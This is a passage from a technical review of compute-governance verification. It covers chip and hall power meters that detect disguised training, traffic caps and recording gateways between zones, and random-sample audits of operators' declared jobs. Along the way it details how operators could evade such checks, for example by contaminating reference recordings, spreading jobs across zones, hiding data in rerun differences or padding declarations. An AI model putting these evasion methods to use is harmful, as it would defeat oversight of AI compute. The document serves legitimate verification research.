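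Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia's chips, including power, temperature and memory use, instead of using external sensors. They made 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their program separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of windows that contained no training. Its accuracy was between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads of kinds it hadn't learned from. It recognised at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several GPUs at once, which is encouraging because large training runs use many chips.

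These results hold only if the operator can't falsify the counters. Rahman and Tajdari say the chip would need a protected way to read them, a signature on the data it sends, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. An external clamp avoids most of these requirements, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would need physical access and would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

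### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Both of those programs need examples of training, including disguised training. Kimpson tested the opposite approach, in which the verifier records only the work the operator has declared and treats anything unlike it as suspicious. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters (weights). The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle.

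The method uses one set of recordings to learn what declared work looks like, then scores each five-second window by how unusual it is. It uses a second set to fix the threshold at the score that 5% of declared windows exceed. An alarm starts when three of five successive windows are above the threshold.

On the recordings, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows with disguised training, although it had never learned from any such windows. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had placed among declared inference, with a typical delay of three seconds, though in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but nearly all of those hours were idle. It raised none during declared inference, but that took up only 28 minutes of the test, too short a time to rule out a rate of as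 many as six an hour.

An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The alarm was on for 99.8% of the time that the GPU did undeclared work unrelated to AI. The method also flagged a run that did the computations of training but discarded every update, so no model was trained. The verifier would have to investigate before accusing anyone.

### When the reference recordings are wrong

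The verifier has to make the reference recordings on the operator's chips, and mistakes in them can disable the method. The verifier would soon notice some of these mistakes. For example, when Kimpson used recordings of text generation alone, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

Other mistakes give no warning. In another test, he left idle recordings out of the set the method learned from but included them in the set used to choose the threshold. Idle time then looked unusual, which pushed the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 training episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so a verifier would have thought it was working perfectly.

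Training in the reference recordings has the same effect. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the threshold, or a minute and a half of training in half an hour of recordings. The method then flagged no windows of the disguised run that most resembled inference. When training made up 7% of the recordings that the method learned from, it no longer flagged ordinary full fine-tuning, though it still caught lighter fine-tuning. In both cases, the method also raised alarms on declared work less often.

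A verifier can test for this by running known training and checking that the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor with the misplaced idle recordings flagged only 0.17% of such training, so one test would have exposed the problem. But a test with ordinary training could miss the problem in the monitor with 18 contaminated windows, which flagged over 99% of that training but missed the disguised run. The test therefore has to use training that closely resembles the declared work.

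It would be better to keep training out of the recordings in the first place, so inspectors have to witness them. Nuclear statisticians' suggestion that inspectors calibrate under close supervision depends on the same condition. One visit may not be enough, because in a rough check with short recordings, a reference from a single day flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days. The reference must also include every kind of declared work. That was manageable for one small model, but a cloud zone with hundreds of customers would need new recordings whenever a customer brought a new kind of job.

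### Recognising training from a hall's power feed

A verifier may not be able to clamp a meter onto every chip, but the detector that Kimpson and colleagues tested on disguised training needs only one meter for a whole facility. It detects the rise and fall in power that occurs about once a second as the chips alternate between computing and exchanging corrections. This rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so the detector uses a method from sonar that tracks a tone as its pitch changes.

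In the simulated facility, one large job, either training or inference, took 90% of the computing load, and small training and fine-tuning jobs took the rest. In five-minute recordings, the detector recognised at least 96% of undisguised large training runs, and it wrongly flagged 1% of recordings in which the large job was inference. It also recognised every run in a test where the run's share of the load fell as low as 20%, so a meter covering a whole hall may be able to detect a training run that uses only a small part of the hall's load.

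The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second, and to 32% with readings averaged over a full second. A meter that reports once a minute can measure total energy but is too slow for detection.

The day-long version of the test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. A longer test would not have caught most of the runs that escaped under the strongest disguise, because the evidence of them did not build up from day to day. When the researchers trained a small model with each of the two most effective disguises, it needed 93% and 267% more computation to reach the same quality. Nobody has shown that the increase would be similar for a frontier model.

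Other workloads can have a similar rhythm. Inference batches can repeat at regular intervals, and an A100's power management produced a slower rhythm of about 0.3 to 0.45 cycles a second. The simulated inference is the weakest part of the study, since the researchers designed it themselves and had no facility data to check it against. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, there will be more false alarms.

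### Where the results disagree

The clearest conflict is between Kimpson's recordings and programs built to Gargiulo and Kulp's design. Kimpson fitted two such programs to Gargiulo and Kulp's published data and tested them on his own recordings. The version fitted only to ordinary recordings completely missed one disguised training run. The version also fitted to recordings of disguised training detected that run, but it classified every window of prompt reading as training. A verifier who used the second version at an inference site could repeatedly accuse an honest operator of training.

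Kimpson got 91% accuracy on the original study's recordings, compared with the 97% that study reported, but he used fewer features and a slower sensor, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the original program. Still, both studies used the same model of GPU, and a zone would contain far more variety. I would trust the 97% as evidence that the pattern exists, but not as the accuracy to expect at a new site.

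The accuracy figures for disguised training are also hard to compare. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that they did better than Rahman and Tajdari on light fine-tuning because their sensor was faster, but the two teams also used different disguises and recordings of different lengths. Kimpson's near-perfect result doesn't include the disguise that both teams found hardest.

Rahman and Tajdari are more optimistic than the work on β. They argue that training will always stand out in energy measurements because it takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text. But a verifier with only a power meter doesn't know how much text the chip processed. The energy per operation on the A100 also varied twofold within a single number format and almost 25-fold across formats, which could easily mask a threefold difference.

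Recognising training also solves less of the accounting problem than the detection rates suggest, because it is most useful in a zone where the operator has declared only inference. If a zone is allowed to train small models, the detector will correctly report training every day, and the verifier will again need to know how much training took place. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The detector would also presumably miss a zone that only produces rollouts for a reinforcement learning run elsewhere, because the zone's power use would look like inference.

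### Chip, rack or hall

None of these studies put a verifier's meter on a rack or a hall. The evidence for larger units comes from simulation, and racks have the least evidence, although Kimpson and colleagues consider the rack a likely place for a meter.

| Position | Evidence | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's supply cable | Recordings from single H200s | Recognises training within seconds and identifies the chip | Thousands of sensors and many false alarms |
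| Rack feed | No direct test | Narrows the search to a few dozen chips | Batteries inside the rack could smooth the signal |
| Hall or site feed | Simulated power traces | One meter, and the rhythm of a large run adds up | Cannot show which chips did the training |

False alarms are the main argument against a sensor on every chip. If Kimpson's rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours held for all 5,000 chips in a zone, the zone would produce about 570 an hour. The simulated rate for a facility meter would mean about one a month across 20 zones. With chip sensors, the verifier could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when hundreds of chips raise one together, as they should during a large training run. But a software update might also change every chip's current at about the same time and cause hundreds of false alarms together.

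The rhythm of training also shows more clearly in the power draw of large zones. When chips work in step, their swings in power add up in proportion to the number of chips, while fluctuations in unrelated chips grow only with the square root of that number, as independent meter errors do. With 5,000 chips, the rhythm therefore stands out about 70 times more clearly against that background than it would with one chip. On a single A100, it was only a few watts out of about 370. A chip-hour ledger, by contrast, works better with smaller zones.

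The position of a hall meter matters because some data centres smooth their power demand to protect the electricity grid. Batteries or other storage can charge when the chips draw less power and discharge when they draw more, which flattens the load at the site's main meter. Kimpson and colleagues recommend putting a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which charges and discharges as the chips' demand changes. If the storage is inside the racks, the verifier has to put meters there too.

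A practical arrangement might combine a fast meter on each hall's feed with clamps on a small random sample of chips. Suppose a training run uses 1,000 of a zone's 5,000 chips. Twenty clamps would have a 99% chance of covering at least one of those chips, and at Kimpson's rate they would raise two or three false alarms an hour. For a 72-chip job, the chance would fall to 25%. The operator also mustn't know which chips the verifier has sampled, so every chip might need an identical sealed cover over its supply cable, with or without a sensor inside.

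## Tests of limiting and recording traffic between zones

Power meters can expose a hidden job that fills one zone, but not the same job spread thinly over all of them. However, the parts of a spread job still have to exchange results. Without that exchange, an operator who hides a little training in each of 20 zones gets 20 small models instead of one large one. A verifier can make thinly spread work much less useful by narrowing the links between zones, or make it visible by recording what crosses them. Neither measure shows how many chip-hours a zone used, and neither prevents or reveals hidden work that needs no exchange, such as many small, unrelated experiments.

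### Why training needs more traffic than inference

A model with hundreds of billions of weights needs a group of chips to hold it. To train faster, the operator gives many groups a copy of the same model and repeats four steps:

1. Each group takes a different batch of text and runs the forward pass.
2. Each group runs the backward pass, which produces a gradient, a list with one correction for every weight.
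3. The groups exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Each group applies the average to its weights, so that all the copies are the same again.

Most of the traffic between groups comes from the third step, because a gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. Inference has no such step, because a group's answers don't depend on what the other groups are doing. Chips within a group exchange a lot of data during both training and inference, so a boundary must enclose whole groups to avoid disrupting inference.

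MIRI estimates the traffic needed to train and to serve DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. In training, each group sends a two-byte correction for every weight, or 1.34 terabytes per step, and receives as much. If a step takes ten seconds, that is 134 gigabytes a second in each direction. When 72 GPUs serve the model, each handles at most about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. At two bytes per token, the whole group needs about 1.4 megabytes a second, roughly 90,000 times less than in training.

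The table shows how long it would take to send one such gradient one way over links of different speeds. The first speed is the combined speed of the links inside a recent 72-GPU Nvidia rack, according to the technology news site VentureBeat.

| Link | Speed | Time for one gradient of 1.34 TB |
|---|---|---|
| All links inside a rack | 130 TB a second | 0.01 seconds |
| Ordinary link between MIRI's two test servers | 12.5 GB a second | 1.8 minutes |
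| Lucid Computing's proposed cap for a rack | 125 MB a second | 3 hours |
| MIRI's proposed cap for a server | 1 MB a second | 15.5 days |

A large training run needs many thousands of steps, so even three hours per step would rule out ordinary training.

### MIRI's test on four GPUs

MIRI tested the idea in July 2026 on a tiny cluster of two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs. Software on each server reported that server's traffic every 15 seconds. The researchers ran ordinary training on two language models, one of them Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights. For inference, they had one model answer questions, a second draw images and a third make five-second videos.

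Training used an average of 2 to 3 GB a second of traffic between the servers, while answering questions used about 10 kilobytes (KB) a second. Image generation used the most traffic of the inference jobs, with bursts of up to 700 KB a second when a request arrived every two seconds. Based on these measurements, the researchers chose a cap of 1 MB a second. As a less strict alternative, they suggest alarms that go off when traffic exceeds that rate or when a server sends more than 2 GB in an hour.

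MIRI says that ordinary training under the cap would not finish in a reasonable time, but it doesn't give a measured slowdown. Elsewhere it mentions a factor of 100 as an example of the slowdown a reasonable limit would cause. That figure looks cautious, since a run that needs 2 GB a second and gets 1 MB a second would take about 2,000 times as long.

In this set-up, the cap would not slow text inference once the model was running. Image generation comes closer to the cap. A server that generated images twice as fast would probably exceed it, and one that sent 700 KB a second for an hour would send 2.5 GB in total and set off the hourly alarm.

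Loading a model is a bigger problem, because a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight and would need 39 hours to load through the cap. MIRI suggests allowing rare bursts, or having a server that the verifier trusts check the weights and pass them in. The direction of traffic helps a monitor tell loading from training, since loading moves data only one way and training moves it both ways.

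The figure of 1 MB a second also doesn't carry over directly to a larger zone, since MIRI estimates that 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1 would need 1.4 MB a second. The format of the answers affects the required rate even more. Cankaya and colleagues point out that chatbot services often send each token separately, in about 200 bytes of packaging. They assume 2,000 tokens a second per GPU, at which rate a 72-GPU rack would send 29 MB a second. An honest operator under a tight cap would have to send bare tokens out of the zone and add the packaging outside.

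The test provides little evidence about a dishonest operator, because the monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines. MIRI admits that faking the software's readings would be trivial. The software also monitored only the connections the researchers were using, so it would have missed traffic on a separate management network. MIRI still concludes that network limits are promising and easy to set up, and calls for tests on realistic hardware and by people who try to defeat the limits.

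### Training methods that communicate less

Traffic caps work only while training needs far more traffic than inference, and researchers have been working for years to reduce the traffic training needs. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. Each group of chips trains alone for perhaps 100 or 500 steps, then sends the others the total change in its weights. The groups average these changes and continue training.

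MIRI included a DiLoCo run in its test, with the servers exchanging data every 500 steps. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, and training still made progress. The link was idle most of the time, but bursts reached 150 to 200 MB a second, far above the alarm level, so the monitor detected the run easily. However, this was a basic version that did not smooth out its traffic. The researchers also hadn't switched on a cap, so none slowed the run.

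Lucid Computing summarises other results in its AI-written appendix. INTELLECT-1, a 2024 training run of a model with about 10 billion weights, reportedly cut traffic between copies of the model about 400-fold, partly by sending less precise numbers. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, sends even less precise numbers and does so while the chips keep computing.

A rough calculation shows how these reductions would affect a cap. It starts from the 134 GB a second that DeepSeek-R1 would need for ordinary training and assumes that the same reductions work for a model of that size, which no public run has shown. Each entry is the traffic that training needs divided by the traffic that the cap allows. If the chips have to wait for the network, it is also roughly how many times longer the run would take.

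| Cap per group | Ordinary training | 100 times less traffic | 400 times less traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB a second | 134,000 | 1,340 | 340 |
| 125 MB a second | 1,070 | 11 | 3 |

The tighter cap would still make such a run impractically slow. The looser cap might only triple the run's length, which an operator could offset by using three times as many chips. Smaller models need proportionally less traffic, so caps constrain them less.

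Reinforcement learning could weaken caps further, because the machines that produce rollouts can work with small weight updates between steps. MIRI leaves open whether a cap would prevent this kind of training, or light fine-tuning that changes few weights. Some people who work on verification doubt that the prototypes built so far would slow training much.

### Lucid Computing's random routing

Lucid Computing proposes the looser cap in the table and relies on two further obstacles. The first is that each pod has just enough memory to serve the largest model the rules allow. Lucid assumes a model of 6 trillion weights, which a 72-GPU rack can hold. Training needs more memory than inference, so an operator training a model ten times larger would have to spread each copy over dozens of racks. DiLoCo doesn't help much there, because the racks sharing a copy have to exchange intermediate results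 for every token instead of waiting hundreds of steps between exchanges.

The other obstacle is a router that sends each incoming request to a random pod. Pods can receive data only through this router, including data from other pods. Random routing works for users' questions because any pod can answer them. But in a training run, the pod with the model's first layers has to pass its results to a pod with the next layers, and the router will usually send them to the wrong pod.

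Lucid's lower estimate of the slowdown, for a model of 60 trillion weights, makes several assumptions in the operator's favour:

- Without the restrictions, each pod could train on 12,000 tokens a second.
- The operator squeezes one copy of the model into the memory of 16 pods. Each token's results then cross 15 boundaries in the forward pass and 15 in the backward pass.
- Each crossing takes 8,192 bytes, after fourfold compression.
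- One pod in 16 holds the right layers, so a delivery takes 16 attempts on average. The failed attempts use up the allowance of the pods that receive them.

Each pod therefore needs 12,000 × 30 × 8,192 × 16 bytes of traffic a second, or about 47 GB. This is about 380 times the cap, and Lucid rounds the resulting slowdown down to at least 350-fold. The factor of 16 comes from random routing, without which the slowdown would be about 24-fold. Lucid calculates that with a 350-fold slowdown, its example run of 69 million chip-hours would occupy 10,000 racks for about four years.

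This is a vendor's estimate for an untested design, and it depends on the hidden model being much larger than the ones the pods serve. Lucid concedes that its guarantees are weaker for smaller models, and a model that fits in one pod can be trained there without any traffic crossing the boundary.

### A gateway that records everything that leaves

A cap restricts the amount of traffic, whatever it contains. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed for the edge of a data centre would let traffic through at close to normal speed and keep evidence of all of it. It would usually sit just inside the point where the internet's encryption ends. Outgoing data would go through these steps:

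1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's addressing information that the sender can choose freely, since an operator could hide messages in them. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
2. Passive taps copy the traffic. These are optical splitters, which divide the light in a glass fibre between two fibres and contain no electronics.
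3. A processor computes a fingerprint of each group of packets, a 256-bit number that would change if anyone altered the data. Only the fingerprints go to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data.
4. Later, the verifier picks fingerprints at random. For each one, the operator has to submit the original data to a secure facility, which checks that it matches the fingerprint and that the declared work would have produced it.

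The verifier need only challenge a random sample of records. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of including at least one false one, however much traffic there is.

The taps solve the problem that an operator would not want a rival government's chip reading its customers' messages, and the rival would not rely on a chip from the operator. According to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A splitter on the line that carries the fingerprints lets the operator calculate them independently and confirm that the verifier's device sends nothing else. The operator's equipment controls the timing on that line, and the verifier uses another splitter to check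 that this equipment has not changed the fingerprints.

Whoever chose the random values for step 1 could use them to send a message, so each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random. Each side then relies only on its own processors and on glass parts that either side can examine under a microscope.

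Storing the recorded traffic would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs serving a chatbot would send out up to 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is 1,000 TB), nearly all of it overhead added to the tokens. Hard drives to hold that would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The verifier would need another 200 petabytes to store a fingerprint of every packet, but just over one petabyte if each fingerprint covered 150 packets.

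Larger groups of packets also protect customers. If a packet held a single token in standard packaging, the verifier could identify the token by computing the fingerprints of all 200,000 or so possibilities. It could not feasibly guess the contents of 100 packets at once.

### What the gateway misses

The gateway covers data that leaves the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it does not stop hidden work inside and only makes it harder to get the results out. An operator could train a model on undeclared chip-hours and store it on the site's own disks without sending any data through the gateway. The design also doesn't limit secret messages coming in.

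Even outgoing traffic can still leak information. When the verifier's facility repeats a piece of inference, the answer may differ slightly from the original for innocent reasons, and an operator could hide information in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the worst case at 0.1 bits per token, or 40 megabits a second for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. At that rate, a finished 1 TB model could leave the site in under three days.

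The same leak would matter much less at the boundary of a small zone. At 0.1 bits per token, a rack of 72 GPUs could leak about 1.8 KB a second, and sending a single gradient for DeepSeek-R1 would take 24 years. Moving the gateway inward and checking the recorded answers that strictly would therefore restrict training across racks about 550 times more tightly than MIRI's cap. It would still be poor protection against someone removing an existing model.

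When the paper appeared in June 2026, the gateway existed as a design and a simulation in Python. The simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, because other groups have built most of the parts for other purposes. MIRI also mentions physical network taps that Ulyssean and Amodo have prototyped, and a limiter that Amodo built for single server trays.

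Traffic between chips is harder to record than traffic leaving the building. Cankaya distinguishes three networks inside an AI data centre. The first carries users' questions, the answers and the engineers' commands. The second connects the chips to storage, so a tap there would show which datasets and weights the chips loaded and which checkpoints they saved. The third carries gradients and other intermediate results between chips, in such volumes that Cankaya expects verifiers to record only random samples.

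A tap on the links between racks misses traffic that stays within one rack. Links inside racks are mostly copper, which a passive splitter can't divide. Tapping them would require cooperation from the makers of the switches or signal repeaters, and at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start. For now, a rack is probably the smallest zone for which a verifier could record the traffic crossing the boundary with simple optical taps.

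### A data centre partitioned against thieves

Companies have their own reasons to control what crosses a boundary, because a competitor or a foreign government might steal their models. MIRI notes that Anthropic's security measures for its more capable models include limits on outgoing traffic. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes much further and proposes a building used only for inference, divided into strictly separate parts and designed to withstand the most capable state attackers. Data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction, would control the traffic, and engineers would prove mathematically that the rules for exchanges between the parts work as intended.

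A zone scheme could borrow the partitions and diodes from RAND's design, but that design protects an honest operator from outsiders, so it can leave the operator in charge of the equipment. A verifier has to assume that the operator might cheat. Nothing in RAND's summary suggests that the partitions track chip-hours, either.

To get a strong boundary, RAND accepts limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. Because of these restrictions, it recommends these buildings only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says that proven technology is enough to build one today, but it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

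### What a boundary must do, and what it costs honest users

Caps and taps only work if data can't go around them, so they have to cover every path between zones, including the storage and management networks. Cankaya notes that this is easier when the networks are physically separate, and that several taps along one route can reveal traffic taking an unexpected path. Data can also leave without a cable. For example, a technician could carry out a full gradient for DeepSeek-R1 on one pocket-sized hard drive. Cankaya therefore proposes that the verifier continuously monitor who enters the data centre and what equipment they handle, and install sensors for radio and sound signals from the servers.

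Each zone must also be small relative to the rule's compute threshold, because traffic limits have no effect on a job that stays inside one zone. With the chips in Lucid's example, running at 40% utilisation, a single rack could perform 7.5 × 10^23 operations in a month, less than 1% of the former US reporting threshold of 10^26. A zone of 5,000 such chips could pass 10^26 in about two months without sending anything across its boundary. For a rule at that level, a cap around each zone of this size would achieve little, and the verifier would depend on meters inside the zone.

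Caps are also unsuitable for zones used for declared training. A large training run has to send traffic across zone boundaries all day, so the verifier would have to record that traffic instead, which costs more. If an operator moves servers between inference and training every night, as DeepSeek does, someone would have to lift the caps each evening and restore them each morning, and the verifier would have to check both changes.

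Cankaya thinks monitoring equipment should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These figures don't include the work of explaining the traffic. The network that carries users' questions also carries engineers' remote sessions, file transfers and other customers' data, and Cankaya considers it an open question whether an operator could explain everything that leaves a zone.

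Under Lucid Computing's design, much of the extra computation would come from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a web browser. The tools would have to run outside the pod, and every result would come back as a new request to a random pod. That pod would have none of the earlier work in memory, so it would have to process the whole history again. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests and its history grows by 2,000 tokens each time. A single pod that kept the history in memory would process 100,000 tokens in total, while randomly chosen pods would process 2.55 million, about 25 times as many. Lucid says the effect of random routing on performance needs more research.

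## Designs for auditing work that leaves no stock behind

A verifier can't count chip-hours after they have been used, and the largest entry in each zone's ledger is the operator's own list of jobs. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* points out that a power meter can't even confirm that a declared job ran. The verifier therefore needs evidence that was recorded while the chips were running and can't be changed afterward, and a way to test the operator's list against it.

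### From declaration to follow-up

Most designs follow a similar sequence. Cankaya describes one in detail, in a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI):

1. The operator declares its jobs. It also keeps a manifest, which matches each job to a stretch of recorded data.
2. While a job runs, network taps send the verifier commitments to the recorded data, as in the gateway design.
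3. Later, the verifier picks some of the commitments at random.
4. The operator hands the matching data, weights and settings to a trusted cluster, a small group of machines that both sides have secured. The cluster runs that part of the job again.
5. The cluster compares the new result with the recorded one.
6. If the results differ, the two sides investigate under rules they agreed in advance.

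The commitments must reach the verifier before it chooses the sample. Otherwise the operator could write truthful records for the chosen jobs alone.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a version that records memory instead of traffic. A secure device takes snapshots of a chip's memory at random moments and stores a commitment to each one. The operator must later produce the snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how the memory changed from one snapshot to the next. Petrie and Aarne warn that the audit could take skilled engineers a long time.

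Cankaya separates three kinds of failure. If the operator can't produce data that matches a commitment, it has failed the check outright. If the data match but the rerun gives a different result, the operator may have lied about the job, recorded a wrong setting or had a technical fault. If the trusted machines produce different results, they release nothing, and both sides investigate.

An operator will be tempted to blame any mismatch on faulty hardware. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of random memory errors, one that found up to one error per billion device-hours and another that found up to thirty. Even at the higher rate, the chance of such an error in 300 sampled chip-hours is about one in 100,000. AI clusters may be less reliable, since Llama 3's training had about 20,000 interruptions of all kinds per billion GPU-hours. But even if every interruption had silently changed a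 result, the chance of one in 300 sampled chip-hours would be only 0.6%. A single mismatch might be an accident, but several would be hard to attribute to faulty hardware.

### What a random sample can find

If a fraction f of the entries is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With 1% of the entries false and 300 checks, this comes to 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, whatever the size of the site.

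Entries differ in size, though, and one false entry among thousands could account for a third of a zone's monthly chip-hours. The verifier can allow for this by choosing chip-hours at random and checking the job declared for each one. Suppose the operator of the hypothetical site, which has 72 million chip-hours a month, hides a job of one million chip-hours by declaring harmless work that never ran. A random sample of about 215 chip-hours has a 95% chance of including at least one that was falsely declared.

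Spreading a job across zones helps hide it from zone meters, but not from a random sample. The sample is just as likely to include a false entry whether the false entries are in one zone or spread over all twenty, because an entry for work that never ran is false in any zone.

However, sampling tests only the entries that the operator made. If the operator leaves the hidden job off the list, every entry is true and the list passes every check. The job could then show up only as unaccounted chip-hours in the zone's balance. The operator must either leave that gap or cover it with false entries, so the verifier needs the balance to find gaps and the sample to find false entries.

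Checking training takes much more computation than checking inference. The trusted cluster can check a chatbot by repeating individual answers, but for training, Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints. If a run on 5,000 chips saves a checkpoint every half-hour, repeating 300 of these stretches would keep a rack of 72 similar chips busy for 14 months. If the verifier could instead repeat 300 single steps of ten seconds each, the same rack would need about 58 hours, assuming it had enough memory for the model. The operator would then have to store the model's state at every step, or be able to rebuild it on request.

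### Reruns that don't match exactly

A rerun may give a slightly different result even when nobody has cheated, because a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Chips round as they calculate, so the order affects the result. On a calculator that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, but 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 gives 101.

Baker and colleagues list six causes of differences between an original inference run and its repeat, and propose a remedy for each. For example, the operator can record the seeds of its random number generators, let the verifier repeat whole batches of requests instead of single ones, and use whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same sum in any order. They consider exact replication of inference feasible with little overhead.

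Cankaya's design would let operators keep their usual arithmetic if they avoid operations whose order depends on timing and record what determines the rounding: the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model is divided among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes during inference. With these records, other hardware can reproduce the original order of operations. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a language model with 4 billion weights, but has not yet made the program efficient.

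The verifier could also accept small differences, but it would then have to choose a tolerance. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) concludes that this tolerance limits the check more than the number of samples does. Its tests include a cheat who knows the rule, runs the task five times, works out the tolerance the verifier will use, and submits whichever of four candidate answers is closest to the genuine results. A verifier that needs a wide tolerance to accommodate honest operators can't compensate simply by checking more often.

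The evidence on training is more limited. Baker and colleagues report that in some experiments, random hardware variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

### Where the rerun takes place

The trusted cluster handles the operator's weights and its customers' messages, so the operator must be sure that nothing leaks. The verifier must also be sure that the cluster repeats the work. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

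Cankaya proposes at least three small clusters from different suppliers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They sit inside the operator's data centre, cut off from all other networks, and receive the same inputs. A result leaves only if all of them agree, and it reveals little more than whether the sample passed. The AI chips that do the heavy calculation don't need to be trustworthy. A simpler, more secure device gives them the inputs but withholds the declared answer, so a compromised chip can't copy it.

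A malicious verifier could still leak one bit at a time by making its machine fail on purpose. The two sides would therefore agree on a maximum number of faults.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was correct without revealing its data, might eventually replace the trusted cluster. In one test that Cankaya cites, an A100 GPU took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. Those 100 GPUs would be a small share of a fleet of 200,000, but a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many proving GPUs if the observed trend holds. The proofs also use whole numbers, so they don't reproduce a chip's rounded results exactly.

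Any of these checks requires someone to keep customers' data until the verifier has chosen its sample, and some AI companies promise not to keep it at all. Baker and colleagues suggest several compromises:

- The operator could delete the data after a few days if no discrepancy has appeared.
- Large customers could store their own records and supply them on request.
- The verifier could choose from the commitments without seeing the data, and the operator would store only the chosen items.
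- Customers with little data could simply confirm their use.

The last option has a weakness that matters for the ledger. A small customer might not notice if the operator answered its questions with a smaller model than the declared one, which would leave the operator with spare chip-hours. Storage costs roughly 0.01% as much as the inference, or less.

### Three ways to credit declared work

A successful rerun shows that a job gives the declared result, but the ledger also needs the number of chip-hours the job used. Baker and colleagues set out three ways to estimate that number.

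The first assumes that the operator worked efficiently:

chip-hours credited = declared model operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose the chips in a zone were active for 3 million chip-hours, and each chip can do 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. The operator declares a training run of 4.32 × 10^24 model operations, counting each necessary step once. If the verifier assumes 45% utilisation, it credits the run with about 2.67 million chip-hours, and an honest operator that reached only 40% can't explain the other 330,000. If the verifier assumes 40%, an operator that secretly reached 45% can hide about 330,000 chip-hours of other work.

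The second method compares operations instead of chip-hours. The verifier uses power readings to estimate how many operations the chips executed, then compares that estimate with the declared model operations multiplied by the allowed ratio of hardware to model operations. If the chips in the example repeated a quarter of the necessary steps, an allowed ratio of 1.25 accounts for everything they executed, while a ratio of 1 leaves a fifth of the executed operations unexplained. The hard part is estimating operations from power, as the A100 measurements showed.

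The third method counts the chip-hours in which sensors recorded the pattern expected from verified work. The verifier would learn this pattern by running the work on similar hardware of its own. Kimpson's monitor learns on the operator's own chip, so it does not have to apply a pattern learned on one machine to another. However, he did not test it against an operator that tailored its disguise of the work to the monitor.

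| Method | What happens to recomputed steps | What a padded declaration gains |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient execution | They earn no credit, so they look like inefficiency | Extra chip-hours for every false operation |
| Estimate executed operations | The allowed ratio covers them up to a limit | Extra operations, multiplied by the allowed ratio |
| Match physical patterns | They form part of the expected pattern | Nothing, unless the operator can also fake the pattern |

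The first two methods conflict when a verifier applies both strictly to training, because the fastest run usually repeats some steps. The first and third fit together better, because an operator who found a way to exceed the assumed utilisation would probably change the physical pattern too, which could alert the verifier.

### Padded declarations

An operator can pad its declaration by claiming more computation than a job needed. Under the first method, adding 10% to the operations in the example would credit the operator with another 270,000 chip-hours. Every sampled result could still be correct, so a rerun that checks only results would not detect the padding.

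Baker and colleagues describe three ways an operator could overstate how much computing it did. In one, the operator claims to have run the same job more often than it did. The verifier can look for near-identical entries and expect the operator to reuse saved results instead of repeating the job. In another, the operator claims that a large model produced answers that it had in fact predicted with less compute. The verifier can make this harder by asking for intermediate results as well as final answers.

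The third trick is to submit code that contains useless calculations but run a version without them. Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest to counter. The verifier could use a compiler or an AI model to search the code for calculations that don't affect the result. It could also check whether the trained model performs as well as expected for the declared amount of computation, but such predictions are imprecise.

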